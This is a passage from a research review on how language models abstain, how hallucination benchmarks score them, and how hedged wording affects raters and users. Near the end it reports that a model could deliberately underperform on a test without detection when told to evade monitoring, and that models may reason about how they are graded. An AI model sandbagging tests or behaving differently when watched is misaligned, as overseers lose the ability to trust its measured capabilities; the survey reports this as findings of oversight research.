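| Kumaran and colleagues | GPT-4o and large open models | A fifth option beside four answers | A confidence threshold | Abstention rose gradually |
| Kalai and colleagues | Four leading commercial models | Open reply | A threshold and a matching reward | Abstention rose in all cases but one |
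| Wang and colleagues | Ten commercial and open models | The word "ABSTAIN", after which the prompt asked for a best answer | Points lost per error | Almost none |
| Moon | Open models, mostly 3 to 8 billion parameters | Open reply, with or without the "I abstain" line | Same wording as Kalai and colleagues | None, or a slight fall |

The second and fourth studies used the same rule, so wording can't explain why only the larger models responded. Size is the obvious explanation, though the commercial models also differ in their training and reason before they answer. The difference between the second and third studies is harder to attribute to size, because RiskEval also included fairly capable models. The wording and the kind of question are more likely explanations. No experiment has varied size, format and wording together, so we can only guess how much each contributes.

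### Moving the threshold outside the model, or training it in

If a model can't set its own cut-off, a developer can set one for it. Moon made the 12 checkpoints answer every question, corrected P(True) using labelled answers to questions from the same sets, and kept the answers whose corrected P(True) was above t. The last two columns give points per 100 questions above what a model would earn by always abstaining.

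| t | Coverage, "I abstain" line | Coverage, external threshold | Accuracy, line | Accuracy, external threshold | Gain, line | Gain, external threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 7% | 46% | 82% | 71% | 2.5 | 9.2 |
| 0.75 | 9% | 17% | 84% | 82% | 0.8 | 1.2 |
| 0.9 | 8% | 4% | 81% | 89% | −0.5 | 0.1 |

The external threshold had a clear advantage at t = 0.5, probably because the model answered more questions with it. At 0.75, the difference was too small to be sure of, and at 0.9, neither method gained much.

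The correction also needs labels from the right kind of question. When Moon fitted it on TriviaQA and applied it to PopQA at t = 0.75, the system answered 29% of the questions and scored 7.1 points per 100 questions below always abstaining. The reverse transfer was safer. The correction fitted on PopQA was too cautious for TriviaQA, but at t = 0.5 it still beat always abstaining by 10.4 points.

Moon also trained OLMo 3 to answer when its corrected P(True) was above the threshold stated in the prompt and to say "I don't know" otherwise. The training prompts used thresholds of 0.5 and 0.9. At 0.5, the trained model answered 31% of test questions. At 0.3, which was not used in training, it should have answered more but answered only 17%.

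A version trained on four thresholds behaved much better. It answered 64% of the questions at 0.3, 27% at 0.5 and 5% at 0.75, and almost never reversed a decision. This was a single run with 50% more training examples, and the extra training may explain part of the improvement. The model did better than always abstaining at 0.4 and 0.6, two thresholds it hadn't seen, but not at 0.75.

Training OLMo 3 to state better confidence failed, with two of three runs producing a model that gave 29% confidence for nearly every answer. Both kinds of training worked better on Qwen2.5-7B, where each did better than always abstaining at t = 0.75, though again in a single run. Mohamadi and colleagues had more success with a separate model for each penalty. According to Moon, these models beat an external threshold at high penalties, while a single model given the penalty in the prompt responded to it only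 weakly.

Even the abstention that OLMo 3 did learn was fragile. At t = 0.75, the model trained on two thresholds answered 1% of the questions. When Moon put "Keep your reply to a few words" before each question, that model and the one trained on four thresholds both answered more than 90%.

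## What released systems contain and how they score

Moon could retrain OLMo 3 because its developers publish the weights. Most people use commercial systems, whose developers publish test results but far less about training. Outsiders can learn more only by asking these systems questions and measuring the answers.

### What the developers disclose

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026 and called it the most capable model it had broadly deployed. OpenAI says in the training section of its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) that reinforcement learning teaches its reasoning models to think before they answer, try different strategies and recognise their mistakes. Self-checking is therefore a documented aim. But the section gives no reward formula, so readers can't tell from it whether Astra earned a lower reward for a wrong answer than for admitting it didn't know, or whether a verifier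 graded its reasoning.

OpenAI discloses more about one check that runs outside the model. When customers use Astra with tools, a separate system monitors it for misaligned behaviour, not for false statements.

*Honesty & Hallucinations*, an unofficial summary of Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos Preview, describes honesty and fewer hallucinations as core training objectives. Its definition of honesty includes not guessing when confidence is low. Anthropic reports that hallucination is "markedly improved" in a later model, Claude Sonnet 5, compared with Sonnet 4.6.

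If the summary is accurate, Anthropic trains its models to withhold doubtful answers, but its method can't be inferred from that goal. It could use examples of a model declining, human preferences for hedged replies, or a separate reward for abstaining. In open experiments, these methods differed greatly in how many correct answers they led a model to withhold.

Google's factuality benchmark reports how often a model hedges. Hacks/Hackers' *Google's New Benchmark Reveals Wide Gaps in AI Factual Accuracy* recommends paying attention to that figure, but points out that Google's own model leads the table. Google therefore measures hedging, but we can only guess whether it also rewards hedging in training.

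DeepSeek published its whole reward formula for DeepSeekMath-V2, including the verifier's part in it. This is far more detail than OpenAI gives in its training section. But DeepSeekMath-V2 is a mathematics model, so the formula doesn't show that DeepSeek trains its general chat models the same way.

Some components would be invisible to a customer even in ordinary use. For example, a developer could sample several answers in parallel and return the majority answer, and the customer would see a single reply that cost more or took longer. Long reasoning also adds cost and delay.

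Customers can ask for a confidence score in the prompt, as the official prompt for Humanity's Last Exam does. Artificial Analysis, a company that benchmarks commercial models, uses the same prompt for HLE-Diamond, a cleaned-up set of 1,000 questions from that exam. But according to its *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*, the scores it reports count only correct answers, so stating 95% confidence in a wrong answer doesn't lower a model's score.

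### What a hallucination rate counts

Artificial Analysis's own test of factual knowledge does penalise errors. *AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025) introduced it with 6,000 questions on 42 topics, from law and health to software engineering. The current version, released in October 2026, has 3,000 questions. The company removed the 600 questions it had published and those that had become too easy, and added new ones, so scores from the two versions aren't comparable.

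A language model, GPT-5.6 Luna, grades each answer as correct, incorrect, partial or not attempted. Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* defines the hallucination rate as

incorrect ÷ (incorrect + partial + not attempted)

The rate is the share of questions a model answered wrongly out of those it did not get right, so right answers don't appear in this formula. It is easy to mistake for the share of all the model's answers that are wrong.

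On the older version of the test, Artificial Analysis gave GPT-5.5 the highest accuracy of any model, 57%, and press coverage at its release put its hallucination rate at 86%. That rate is the share of wrong answers among the questions the model failed to get right. GPT-5.5 failed to get 43% of the questions right and answered 86% of those wrongly, so it was wrong on about 37% of all questions, which is still a lot.

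The rate can also go up when a model improves. Suppose a model gets 60 of 100 questions right, gets 20 wrong and declines 20. Of the 40 questions it didn't get right, it answered 20 wrongly, so its hallucination rate is 50%. If it then learns the answers to ten of the questions it declined, it still gets 20 wrong, but its rate rises to 20/30, or 67%.

A model can achieve a low rate without knowing anything, since one that declined every question would score 0%. In an earlier ranking by Artificial Analysis, MiniCPM5-1B had the lowest rate, at 1%. Its name indicates about a billion parameters, which is tiny by current standards.

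The net score, which is harder to misread, is the percentage of right answers minus the percentage of wrong ones, with abstentions counting as zero. This is Kalai and colleagues' rule with a penalty of 1 for a wrong answer, which sets the confidence threshold for answering at 50%.

### Scores in late 2026

At the start of November 2026, Artificial Analysis ranked Google's Gemini 4 Carbon first, with a net score of 54, ahead of Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 with 48 and Claude Fable 5.1 with 46. Fable 5.1 had the highest accuracy, 68%. Carbon's hallucination rate was 11%.

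If partial answers score zero, any two of accuracy, hallucination rate and net score determine the third. The table gives the missing figures for two of these models, calculated this way, along with GPT-5.5's results on the older questions for comparison. The percentages in the first three columns are rounded shares of all questions.

| Model | Right | Wrong | Neither | Hallucination rate | Accuracy when answering | Points per 100 questions if an error costs 9 |
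|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 59% | 5% | 37% | 11% | 93% | About 18 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 68% | 22% | 10% | 69% | 76% | About −130 |
| GPT-5.5 (older questions) | 57% | 37% | 6% | 86% | 61% | About −276 |

Fable 5.1 answers more questions correctly, but Carbon is much better at avoiding wrong answers. Carbon is the better choice when the penalty for a wrong answer is more than about 0.54 points.

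By this estimate, Carbon's score would stay above zero even with a penalty of nine points. Kalai and colleagues tested four commercial models on different questions in February 2026, and none scored above zero with that penalty unless it had an outside check.

Carbon now makes so few errors that grading mistakes could noticeably change its measured error rate. If the grader, GPT-5.6 Luna, wrongly marked 1% of all answers as incorrect, those answers would make up about a fifth of Carbon's apparent errors.

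Scores have changed a lot in a year. In November 2025, according to The Decoder's *Gemini 3 Pro tops new AI reliability benchmark*, only four of 40 models scored above zero, and the best of them, Gemini 3 Pro, scored 13. Artificial Analysis later listed its accuracy as 56%. To score only 13 with that accuracy, it must have been wrong on roughly 40% of the questions. Carbon is also right on a little over half, but wrong on about 5%.

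The questions have changed since then, and the removal of easy ones probably hides some gain in knowledge. Even so, most of the difference between the two Gemini models comes from questions that the newer one leaves unanswered. Google has very likely changed how its models handle uncertainty, but the scores don't show whether it used a reward for abstaining, examples of abstaining, or a filter that withholds answers after the model writes them.

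Developers had different priorities a year ago. Artificial Analysis (2025) attributed Anthropic's good results to low hallucination rates, and those of OpenAI and xAI mainly to accuracy. Fable 5.1 has the highest accuracy and an estimated hallucination rate of 69%, which suggests that this division no longer holds.

### Two press claims

News reports about these figures need checking. Voss (2026) reports in *Gemini 4 Carbon Hits 4.2% Hallucination Rate* that Carbon hallucinates "4.2% of the time", citing a 7 November update to AA-Omniscience. Six days earlier, Artificial Analysis had listed Carbon at 11% and another Google model, Gemini 4 Argon, at 4%.

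Carbon's figure could have changed in those six days, but a mix-up of the two models is more likely. Voss describes the 4.2% as the lowest rate among models that were right on at least 45% of the questions. That description fits Argon. Its net score wasn't among the top three, so with a rate of 4% it was right on at most about 49% of the questions.

The phrase "of the time" is wrong for both models. If Argon was right on between 45% and 49% of the questions, it gave wrong answers to only about 2% of all questions. The article makes the same mistake when it reports that Grok 4.2 hallucinated on roughly 22% of questions.

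The other claim, reported in *Enterprise AI Hallucinations Now Have Layered Controls* (Blake, 2026), is that OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Terra, when set to low reasoning effort, brought factual errors on OpenAI's own benchmarks down to 16.7%, from 53.6% before. The article doesn't name the benchmarks. It also doesn't report how often the model declined to answer, so the drop could come from better knowledge, more abstention or both. The claim appeared in the same outlet as the one about Carbon, and is best treated as unconfirmed until someone finds the OpenAI document behind it.

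### A leaderboard that rewards abstention

Kalai and colleagues wanted the main benchmarks to penalize errors, and something close to that now exists. Artificial Analysis ranks models overall by its Intelligence Index, which combines nine tests. One of them, AA-Omniscience, now makes up 15% of the index, with 10% for accuracy and 5% for 1 minus the hallucination rate.

These weights have some odd effects, because the hallucination rate depends on accuracy. Take the estimates for Fable 5.1 and change its response to one question in every hundred:

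| Change | Effect on accuracy | Effect on hallucination rate | Effect on the index |
|---|---|---|---|
| A wrong answer becomes "I don't know" | None | −3.1 points | +0.16 |
| A wrong answer becomes right | +1 point | −1.0 point | +0.15 |
| "I don't know" becomes a right answer | +1 point | +2.2 points | −0.01 |

Fable 5.1's score on the index rises by the same amount whether it replaces a wrong answer with an abstention or with a correct answer, and does not rise when it correctly answers a question it used to decline. Anthropic could therefore raise the model's ranking by training it to abstain where it would have been wrong, without teaching it any new facts.

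The incentive is different for Carbon, which makes few errors. Answering one more question raises its index if it has more than about a 58% chance of being right. The confidence threshold implied by the index therefore depends on a model's other answers, so a model can't work out the threshold from the current question alone.

Some other parts of the index reward guessing over abstaining. On HLE-Diamond, which makes up 10% of the index, a wrong answer scores the same as no answer.

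### Answers with sources

AA-Omniscience measures what a model can recall, but many released systems can also search the web, which should reduce the need to guess. In Kalai and colleagues' experiment, GPT-5 answered about half of SimpleQA's questions correctly. With web search, it reached 95.1%, according to The Decoder's *New benchmark shows AI models still hallucinate far too often*. About 3% of SimpleQA's reference answers are thought to be wrong, so there is little room left for improvement.

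In early 2026, researchers in Switzerland and Germany released a harder test, HalluHard. It has 950 opening questions about legal cases, research, medical guidelines and programming. A second model, playing the user, asks two follow-up questions, so each conversation has three turns. The table gives hallucination rates for the two leading systems.

| Model | Without search | With search |
|---|---|---|
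| Claude Opus 4.5 | About 60% | About 30% |
| GPT-5.2 Thinking | 53.8% | 38.2% |

Both companies have since released newer models, so these figures describe systems from around the start of 2026. The figures are still useful for seeing where search helps.

A reference error is a citation to a source that doesn't exist, and a content error is a citation to a source that doesn't support the claim. On research questions, search cut Claude Opus 4.5's reference error rate from 38.6% to 7% and its content error rate from 83.9% to 29.5%. GPT-5.2 Thinking with search had a reference error rate of 6.4% and a content error rate of 51.6%.

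A program that only confirms that each cited page exists would therefore miss most of the problem. A useful citation check has to compare the source with the claim. This makes it a verifier, and like other verifiers, it may accept claims it can't assess.

Hallucination rates rose from turn to turn, and between 3% and 20% of the false references from the first turn came up again later. The researchers attribute this to models receiving their own earlier mistakes as part of the input and building on them. Rates fell only in programming, perhaps because requests get narrower as a conversation goes on, from building a program to fixing one function.

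Larger models did better within each family, with rates of 85.1% for GPT-5-nano and 71.8% for GPT-5. Reasoning helped less reliably. DeepSeek's reasoning model did no better than its ordinary one, and models that reasoned more wrote longer answers with more claims, which gave them more chances to be wrong.

A separate experiment used 350 short questions to test when models decline to answer. They often declined questions about things the researchers had invented, but hallucinated far more often when asked about real but obscure things, such as a rarely cited paper or a work in a local gallery. According to The Decoder, the researchers' explanation is that scattered traces in the training data are enough to trigger an answer but not a correct one. This fits Lindsey and colleagues' finding that, in Claude 3.5 Haiku, features for a familiar name suppressed the model's tendency to decline.

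GPT-5.2 Thinking also shows how much a hallucination rate depends on the questions and on whether it counts claims or responses. Press coverage of OpenAI's system card reported that 0.8% of the model's claims were incorrect, and that 5.8% of its responses contained at least one major error with browsing and 10.9% without. The prompts resembled ordinary ChatGPT conversations. The same model's rate was 38.2% on HalluHard, which researchers designed to be difficult.

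Telling a system to flag its uncertainty may also reduce hallucinations. Blake cites a study by First Page Sage, a marketing firm, in which this instruction cut them by 26.9%. Voss reports that in the firm's research, systems that declined to answer more often also hallucinated less. Neither article describes the method well enough to judge these results. A system that declined more questions would hallucinate less even if it chose which ones to decline at random.

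### Agents that may give up

An agent that works for hours on a task needs to judge whether it will succeed. The direct way to test this judgment is to ask the agent for its probability of success before it starts (confidence about a question) and again when it finishes (confidence in an answer), then compare both estimates with the results. The second estimate should be more accurate, because by then the agent may have run its code or checked its figures.

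Several of the tests that Artificial Analysis runs give the agent a tool for abandoning the task, which it calls with a reason. In AA-Briefcase, which simulates weeks of office work, the agent may use the tool only if the task is impossible, for example because a file is missing, and the prompt forbids using it "to escape difficulty". An agent that expects to fail a possible task is supposed to submit its attempt anyway, so how often agents give up is weak evidence of whether they can predict failure.

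The scoring also discourages abstention. In Harvey LAB-AA, a set of 120 legal tasks, an abandoned task scores zero, the same as the worst possible submission. Even an agent with a 1% chance of success therefore scores higher on average by submitting than by abandoning the task.

The latest version of that test does penalise unsupported statements. One model flags statements in the agent's documents that may be false, and another, acting as a sceptic, checks each flag against the case files and can dismiss it. If a single serious hallucination remains, the agent scores zero for the whole task. Artificial Analysis says it added the check after Harvey, the legal technology company behind the test, found that hallucinations were a main reason experts preferred one thorough document over another.

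This gives the agent a reason to leave out a doubtful statement that the task doesn't require. If the task does require the statement, the agent also loses the full pass by leaving it out, so it might as well guess. The checkers compare documents only with the case files, so they don't check for invented court rulings.

The average number of hallucinations per task excludes abandoned tasks, so a model that gave up on the hardest tasks would look more reliable by that measure, though its overall score would not improve.

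AA-AnalystAgent tests how reliably an agent analyzes data. The agent attempts each of 80 questions five times and gets credit for a question only if all five answers are right. The reasoning is that an analyst's work is useful only if nobody has to check it again.

Different agents can get the same result on this measure. An agent that is right 90% of the time on every question, with independent errors, would score 0.9⁵, or 59%. So would an agent that is always right on 59% of the questions and always wrong on the rest. Rerunning a question could reveal the first agent's mistakes but not the second's. Artificial Analysis also calculates average accuracy per attempt, which would be 90% for the first agent and 59% for the second.

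An agent can also claim to have finished work it hasn't done, which is equivalent to confidently stating a false answer. According to *OpenAI’s GPT-6 Astra*, a commentary on the system card by the consultancy Futurum Group, Astra did this much less often in OpenAI's own tests than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol.

### Declining to write code

Programming gives a clearer test of whether a system should have declined, because someone can run the result. Zhou and colleagues, whose method groups programs by their output, first had to define a task that a model ought to refuse. They use the chance that k attempts all fail. If a model writes n programs for a task and c of them pass the tests, the estimate is

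H@k = C(n − c, k) ÷ C(n, k)

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k programs from n. With ten programs, two of them right, and three attempts, this is 56/120, or about 0.47. The model should decline if the value exceeds a chosen tolerance.

One of the paper's examples allows three attempts and sets a tolerance of 0.8. Under those settings, a model should accept a task that it solves only one time in ten, because the chance of three failures is about 0.73, which is below the tolerance. This makes sense if the user has good tests and can pick out the one program that works. If the user simply runs the first program, it will fail nine times in ten, even though the model was right to accept the task by this standard.

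The team generated 256 programs for each task and ran them against reference tests to determine which tasks should be refused. The tasks, which all ask for short Python programs, came from HumanEval (164 problems) and MBPP (nearly 1,000). The team avoided using recall, the share of tasks that should be refused that the system did refuse, as a main measure because a system can score high on it by refusing almost everything. A system can also score well on precision, the share of refusals that were justified, by refusing only the most hopeless tasks. The team therefore also reports F1, which combines precision and recall.

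The models were open and the problems were small. Commercial coding agents change large projects, where the tests may cover only part of what matters. In FrontierCode 2.0, where the task is to make changes that a project's maintainers would accept, a submission that fails any essential check scores zero. Zero is the lowest possible score, so an agent loses no points by submitting code when its confidence is low.

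### What outsiders can and can't find out

Testing a system whose workings are secret can show how often it answers correctly, answers wrongly or declines to answer on a given set of questions. It can also show whether the system tends to decline questions it would otherwise get wrong. Kalai and colleagues tested this in GPT-5-mini by telling it to guess.

The same experiment would partly explain Carbon's results. If Carbon answered freely when told that errors carried no penalty, its abstention must be able to depend on the prompt. If it still declined, the cause could be a rigid habit or an outside filter, and a customer could not tell which. With open weights, a researcher could look for the difference directly.

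A model may also behave differently when it is being tested. OpenAI examined what it calls metagaming, in which a model reasons about how someone will grade or monitor it. OpenAI warns that finding no failures in its alignment tests doesn't establish that Astra is reliable elsewhere. The warning concerns misconduct, but it could apply to abstention too. A model that recognises a test with penalties might decline to answer more often than it would when a user asks a question.

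Reading the model's reasoning is one way to investigate this, but it is becoming less reliable. OpenAI found that Astra controls its written reasoning better than GPT-5.6 Sol did, and that when told to evade monitoring, it could deliberately underperform on a test without being detected. These experiments were adversarial, and OpenAI also found that Astra violated safety restrictions less often than Sol overall.

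Outsiders can guard against one simpler problem, training on the test. Artificial Analysis publishes some of the AA-Omniscience questions and keeps the rest private. When it launched the new version, the scores of 86 models on the two parts were almost perfectly correlated and differed by 0.2 points on average. Developers had had little chance to train on the newly published questions, so this result is mainly a baseline. If a model released next year does much better on the public part, that would suggest it was trained on those questions.

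The scores developers report can change after publication. OpenAI corrected Astra's results on HealthBench, a medical test, 19 days after releasing the model, because it had configured the test wrongly. It also notes that its figures for older models may come from later versions than the original releases, so the same model name can refer to more than one version.

Evidence from real use is harder to turn into a rate. Voss cites a public tracker that had found 1,598 US court cases with AI-invented citations as of June 2026, up from about 200 a year earlier, but nobody counts the filings with real citations. The increase could reflect more lawyers using these systems, more judges checking, or both.

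## How raters and users respond to stated uncertainty

Raters compare a model's answers during preference training, and users decide what to do with its answers after release. If raters mark down expressions of doubt, training tends to remove those expressions, and users then read confident text regardless of the model's internal confidence.

### From ratings to the generator

*Relying on the Unreliable* looked for a rater preference against hedging in four collections of paired texts used to train a reward model, which learns to predict which of two answers raters will prefer. Hedges such as "I'm not sure" appeared in 5.02% of the rejected texts and 4.47% of the preferred ones, so a hedged text won about 47% of its comparisons. Phrases expressing certainty were also slightly more common in rejected texts (2.95% compared with 2.72%). Raters seem to have preferred plain statements with neither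 kind of phrase. But the pairs don't contain the same answer with and without a hedge, so some hedged texts may have lost because they were vague or wrong.

Even a mild preference can have a large effect on the generator. A reward model gives each answer a score R, and its training minimises

−log σ(R(preferred) − R(rejected))

where σ is the logistic function. Suppose raters choose the plain version of an answer over the hedged version 60% of the time. The loss is then lowest when the plain version scores ln(0.6/0.4), or about 0.41, higher. Reinforcement learning trains the generator to maximise this score. Since the plain version always scores higher, a generator that fully optimises the score never hedges, although 40% of the ratings favoured the hedge. Developers usually also penalise the generator for moving far from its starting point, which limits the change.

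The reward model may also exaggerate the raters' preference for plain answers over hedged ones. *Relying on the Unreliable* tested a reward model trained on those four collections by giving it only the openings of answers, such as "I think it's". Plain openings scored 4.03 on average, confident ones 0.82 and hedged ones −1.86. If the scores follow the formula above, the gap between plain and hedged openings implies that raters would choose the plain one more than 99% of the time, but the data show only a slight preference. These fragments were unlike the texts the model was trained on, so the penalty for hedging may be smaller in complete answers.

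*Taming Overconfidence in LLMs* tested reward models on complete answers with random confidence scores added. The models consistently gave a higher reward to an answer with a confidence score of 7 to 10 than to the same answer with a score of 0 to 3, even when raters had rejected the answer. They also ranked the worse of two answers first much more often when it had a high confidence score and the better one had a low score.

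The team then tested whether this bias reaches the generator. They trained Llama 3 8B and Mistral 7B with proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a common reinforcement learning method. Two of the runs used the same prompts, some of which asked for a confidence score, but different reward models. One reward model was ordinary, and the other was trained to give higher scores to high confidence on answers that raters preferred and to low confidence on answers they rejected.

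The corrected reward model produced better-calibrated generators. On GSM8K, it lowered Llama's ECE by 6.44 percentage points compared with ordinary PPO and raised accuracy by 2.73 points. The two runs with matching prompts differed only in the reward model, so comparing them gives good evidence that reward models cause some of the overconfidence. The correction still depends on raters' choices, so a wrong answer that raters like gets a higher reward when the model states it confidently.

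A second remedy leaves the reward model alone. It removes the stated confidence s (from 0 to 1) before scoring the answer, then adds

2 × (answer's score − running average score) × (s − 0.5)

An above-average answer therefore gets a higher reward if the stated confidence is high, and a below-average answer gets a higher reward if it is low. The bonus also lowered ECE, but it is linear in s, so it is highest at a stated confidence of either 0% or 100%.

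Newer reward models still penalise hedging. In *One Bias After Another*, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) tested five, including the leader on a major reward-model benchmark and the older model from *Relying on the Unreliable*. They compared direct answers with the same answers prefaced by "I'm not entirely sure, but I think". All five preferred a wrong answer without the hedge to the same answer with it. Hedging the right answer reduced the models' accuracy at choosing it over a wrong one by an average of 22.6%.

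Fein and colleagues then removed the direction in each reward model's activations that separated hedged answers from direct ones. Afterwards, every model scored direct wording higher on questions where it had ranked the answers correctly, and hedged wording higher where it had ranked them wrongly. The models therefore contained some information about their own reliability, but a general penalty on hedging had masked it.

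This experiment tested reward models, three of which share a training pipeline, not the people who rate answers today. Penalizing hedging also doesn't necessarily discourage outright abstention. In Tulu 3, preference training made the model decline most kinds of unanswerable questions more often.

### What readers infer from the wording

*Relying on the Unreliable* also tested readers. In an imagined game, 25 people saw trivia questions and the opening words of an AI system's answers, and chose whether to rely on each answer or look it up later. They relied on answers with confident openings about 90% of the time and chose to look up answers with hedged openings about 90% of the time. They also relied on answers with plain openings, which expressed neither confidence nor doubt, nearly 90% of the time, so omitting uncertainty had about the same effect on reliance as claiming certainty.

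Other groups of 25 played 50 rounds with complete answers and feedback. Players earned a point for relying on a right answer, lost a point for relying on a wrong one, and scored zero for looking the answer up. The table shows the share of good decisions in two groups whose system used misleading wording on five answers during the first 20 rounds.

| Misleading wording | First 20 rounds | Last 30 rounds |
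|---|---|---|
| Confidence in wrong answers | 76% | 86% |
| Doubt about right answers | 66% | 98% |

In the last 30 rounds, the certainty expressed matched the accuracy of the answers for both groups, but only the group that had seen misplaced doubt recovered fully. People who had seen misplaced confidence also relied on hedged answers more often than the control group. The samples were small. The team also dropped the lowest-scoring fifth of participants to exclude careless ones, so the percentages are probably higher than they would be for people in general.

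*What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (Steyvers, Tejeda et al., 2024) compared people's confidence in a model's answers with the model's own confidence. Each of the 301 participants, recruited online in the United States, read a model's answers and explanations for 40 questions and estimated the chance that each answer was right. They did not see the model's confidence, which the researchers measured from token probabilities for multiple-choice questions and with P(True) for short-answer questions.

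In the first experiment, 122 people read the models' ordinary explanations. In the second, 179 people read explanations that the team had prompted the models to word as "not sure", "somewhat sure" or "sure", regardless of the models' actual confidence. To estimate the effect of matching wording to confidence, the team kept only the trials in which the two happened to match.

| Model | Measure | Model's confidence | Readers, ordinary explanations | Readers, matched wording |
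|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | ECE | 0.104 | 0.264 | 0.150 |
| GPT-3.5 | AUROC | 0.751 | 0.589 | 0.694 |
| PaLM 2 | ECE | 0.154 | 0.291 | 0.225 |
| PaLM 2 | AUROC | 0.746 | 0.602 | 0.652 |
| GPT-4o | ECE | 0.141 | 0.165 | 0.111 |
| GPT-4o | AUROC | 0.781 | 0.593 | 0.689 |

With ordinary explanations, readers were only slightly better than chance at telling right answers from wrong ones, while the models' confidence distinguished them much better. Wording the explanations to match that confidence closed between a third and two-thirds of this gap in AUROC. These figures overstate the benefit because the researchers used the same trials to choose the boundaries between the three wordings. For GPT-3.5, the average AUROC across all the boundaries they tried was 0.649, still above the 0.589 for ordinary explanations.

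Longer explanations made readers more confident in the answers but no better at telling correct answers from incorrect ones. Readers were most confident in long explanations, less confident in short ones, and least confident in replies that gave only the answer and a phrase such as "I am sure". Their average AUROC was 0.54 for long explanations and 0.57 for replies with no explanation, with no evidence of a real difference. Steyvers and colleagues suggest that length may be another reason why raters prefer answers that mislead users, but they didn't test this.

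### Knowing when to doubt and deciding well

In that study, matching the wording to the model's confidence helped participants judge the model's answers more accurately, but it didn't make their own answers to the multiple-choice questions more accurate. They agreed with the model 82% of the time, and when they overruled it, they were right 33% of the time, compared with the model's 39% on the same questions. Most of them lacked specialist knowledge, so a warning that an answer might be wrong didn't help them find the right one.

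In *I'm Not Sure, But*, Kim, Liao and colleagues (2024) asked 404 online workers eight yes-or-no medical questions and let them check any source. One group worked without AI. The other three saw answers based on real output from Microsoft's Copilot in Bing, and half of those answers were wrong. For two of these three groups, half the answers began with a hedge, either in the first person ("I'm not sure, but...") or in general terms ("It's not clear, but..."). The team assigned the hedges at random, so hedged answers were no more likely to be wrong than the others.

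| Measure | AI, no hedges | AI, first-person hedges | AI, general hedges | No AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agreed with the AI's answer | 80.9% | 74.8% | 77.6% | 58.4% |
| Final answer right | 63.9% | 72.8% | 67.9% | 74.2% |
| Confidence in the AI's answers (1–5) | 3.95 | 3.66 | 3.80 | – |
| Belief that the system is trustworthy (1–5) | 3.90 | 3.86 | 4.00 | – |
| Intention to use the system (1–5) | 3.25 | 2.91 | 3.36 | – |

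The "no AI" row for agreement is the share of people who reached the AI's answer on their own. First-person hedges lowered agreement by about 6 percentage points and raised accuracy by about 9. General hedges had weaker effects on both, and these were not statistically significant.

Random hedges can help if they prompt people to check. Participants in the first-person group used their own web searches for 34% of answers when the AI hedged, compared with 23% when it didn't. The hedges may also have made people more careful in general. When the AI was wrong but didn't hedge, this group answered correctly 44% of the time, compared with 33% in the group that never saw hedges.

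The benefit of hedging also depends on how often the system is wrong. In the first-person group, a hedge raised people's accuracy by 8.4 points when the AI was wrong and lowered it by 3.0 points when the AI was right. At those rates, random hedging helps only if the AI is right less than about 74% of the time. A more accurate system would need to hedge on the answers most likely to be wrong. The 74% cut-off is rough because the figures come from an exploratory analysis.

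People who saw first-person hedges made better decisions than those who saw none, but they were less willing to use the system, although both groups rated it about equally trustworthy. A developer who measured success by user approval would have picked the version without hedges, which led to more mistakes.

Explanations and sources also affect how much users rely on a model's answers. In an experiment with 308 people, *Fostering appropriate reliance on large language models* found that explanations increased reliance on both right and wrong answers. Sources reduced reliance on wrong answers, and so did inconsistencies within the explanations, which gave readers a reason for doubt even without a hedge.

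*Not All Uncertainty Is Equal* (2026) compared uncertainty shown for individual tokens, for relations within an answer and for the whole output. Token-level uncertainty made people agree with the AI more often but no better at finding errors. Relation-level uncertainty led people to click fewer links and search the web less, apparently because they relied on the display instead. Showing doubt can therefore have the opposite effect to the one Kim and colleagues found.

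*Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (2026) cites earlier work in which numerical confidence scores brought people's trust closer to the system's accuracy but didn't improve their decisions, because people couldn't tell right answers from wrong ones with the same score.

Most of these participants were laypeople, and a doctor or lawyer might make better use of a hedge. Steyvers and colleagues found no clear advantage for people who rated their knowledge of a topic highly, but self-rated knowledge is a poor substitute for testing professionals.

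### Would users leave a model that often declines?

The commercial argument against abstention is that users see every refusal to answer but notice only some errors. The SimpleQA results for o4-mini and GPT-5-mini show how this could favour the less reliable model. Let n be the share of errors that a user notices, and let each noticed error annoy the user w times as much as an abstention. Adding up abstentions and noticed errors, the total annoyance per 100 questions is

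- o4-mini: 1 + 75nw
- GPT-5-mini: 52 + 26nw

GPT-5-mini comes out ahead only if nw is above about 1.04, so a user who notices one error in three would have to mind each noticed error more than three times as much as an abstention. SimpleQA is deliberately hard, so ordinary use would involve fewer errors and abstentions, but the asymmetry remains.

Developers' choices are consistent with this argument but do not prove it. Yona and colleagues observed in May 2026 that most leading models seldom declined to answer. But benchmark incentives could also explain this, and Gemini 4 Carbon has since topped the AA-Omniscience ranking while leaving more than a third of the questions unanswered. Google was therefore willing to release a model that often abstains on hard questions, though the release does not show how customers react.

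The fall in intention to use the system, from 3.25 to 2.91, is closer to evidence about users, but it only partly supports the argument. Kim and colleagues' system hedged at random and still answered every question, and hedges with general wording didn't lower the intention to use it. Participants were also paid for a single session, so the study couldn't measure whether dissatisfied users would leave or whether people harmed by a confident error would come back.

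Conversation logs alone can't settle this argument. *Signals, Evidence, and Context* (2026) notes that logs record what users say next but reveal little about what users privately believe or later decide. Someone who acts on a wrong answer may end the conversation as satisfied as someone who got a right one. A company could test the argument by randomly assigning users to versions of a model that decline more or less often, then comparing how many people still use each version months later and how often each version's errors harmed them.
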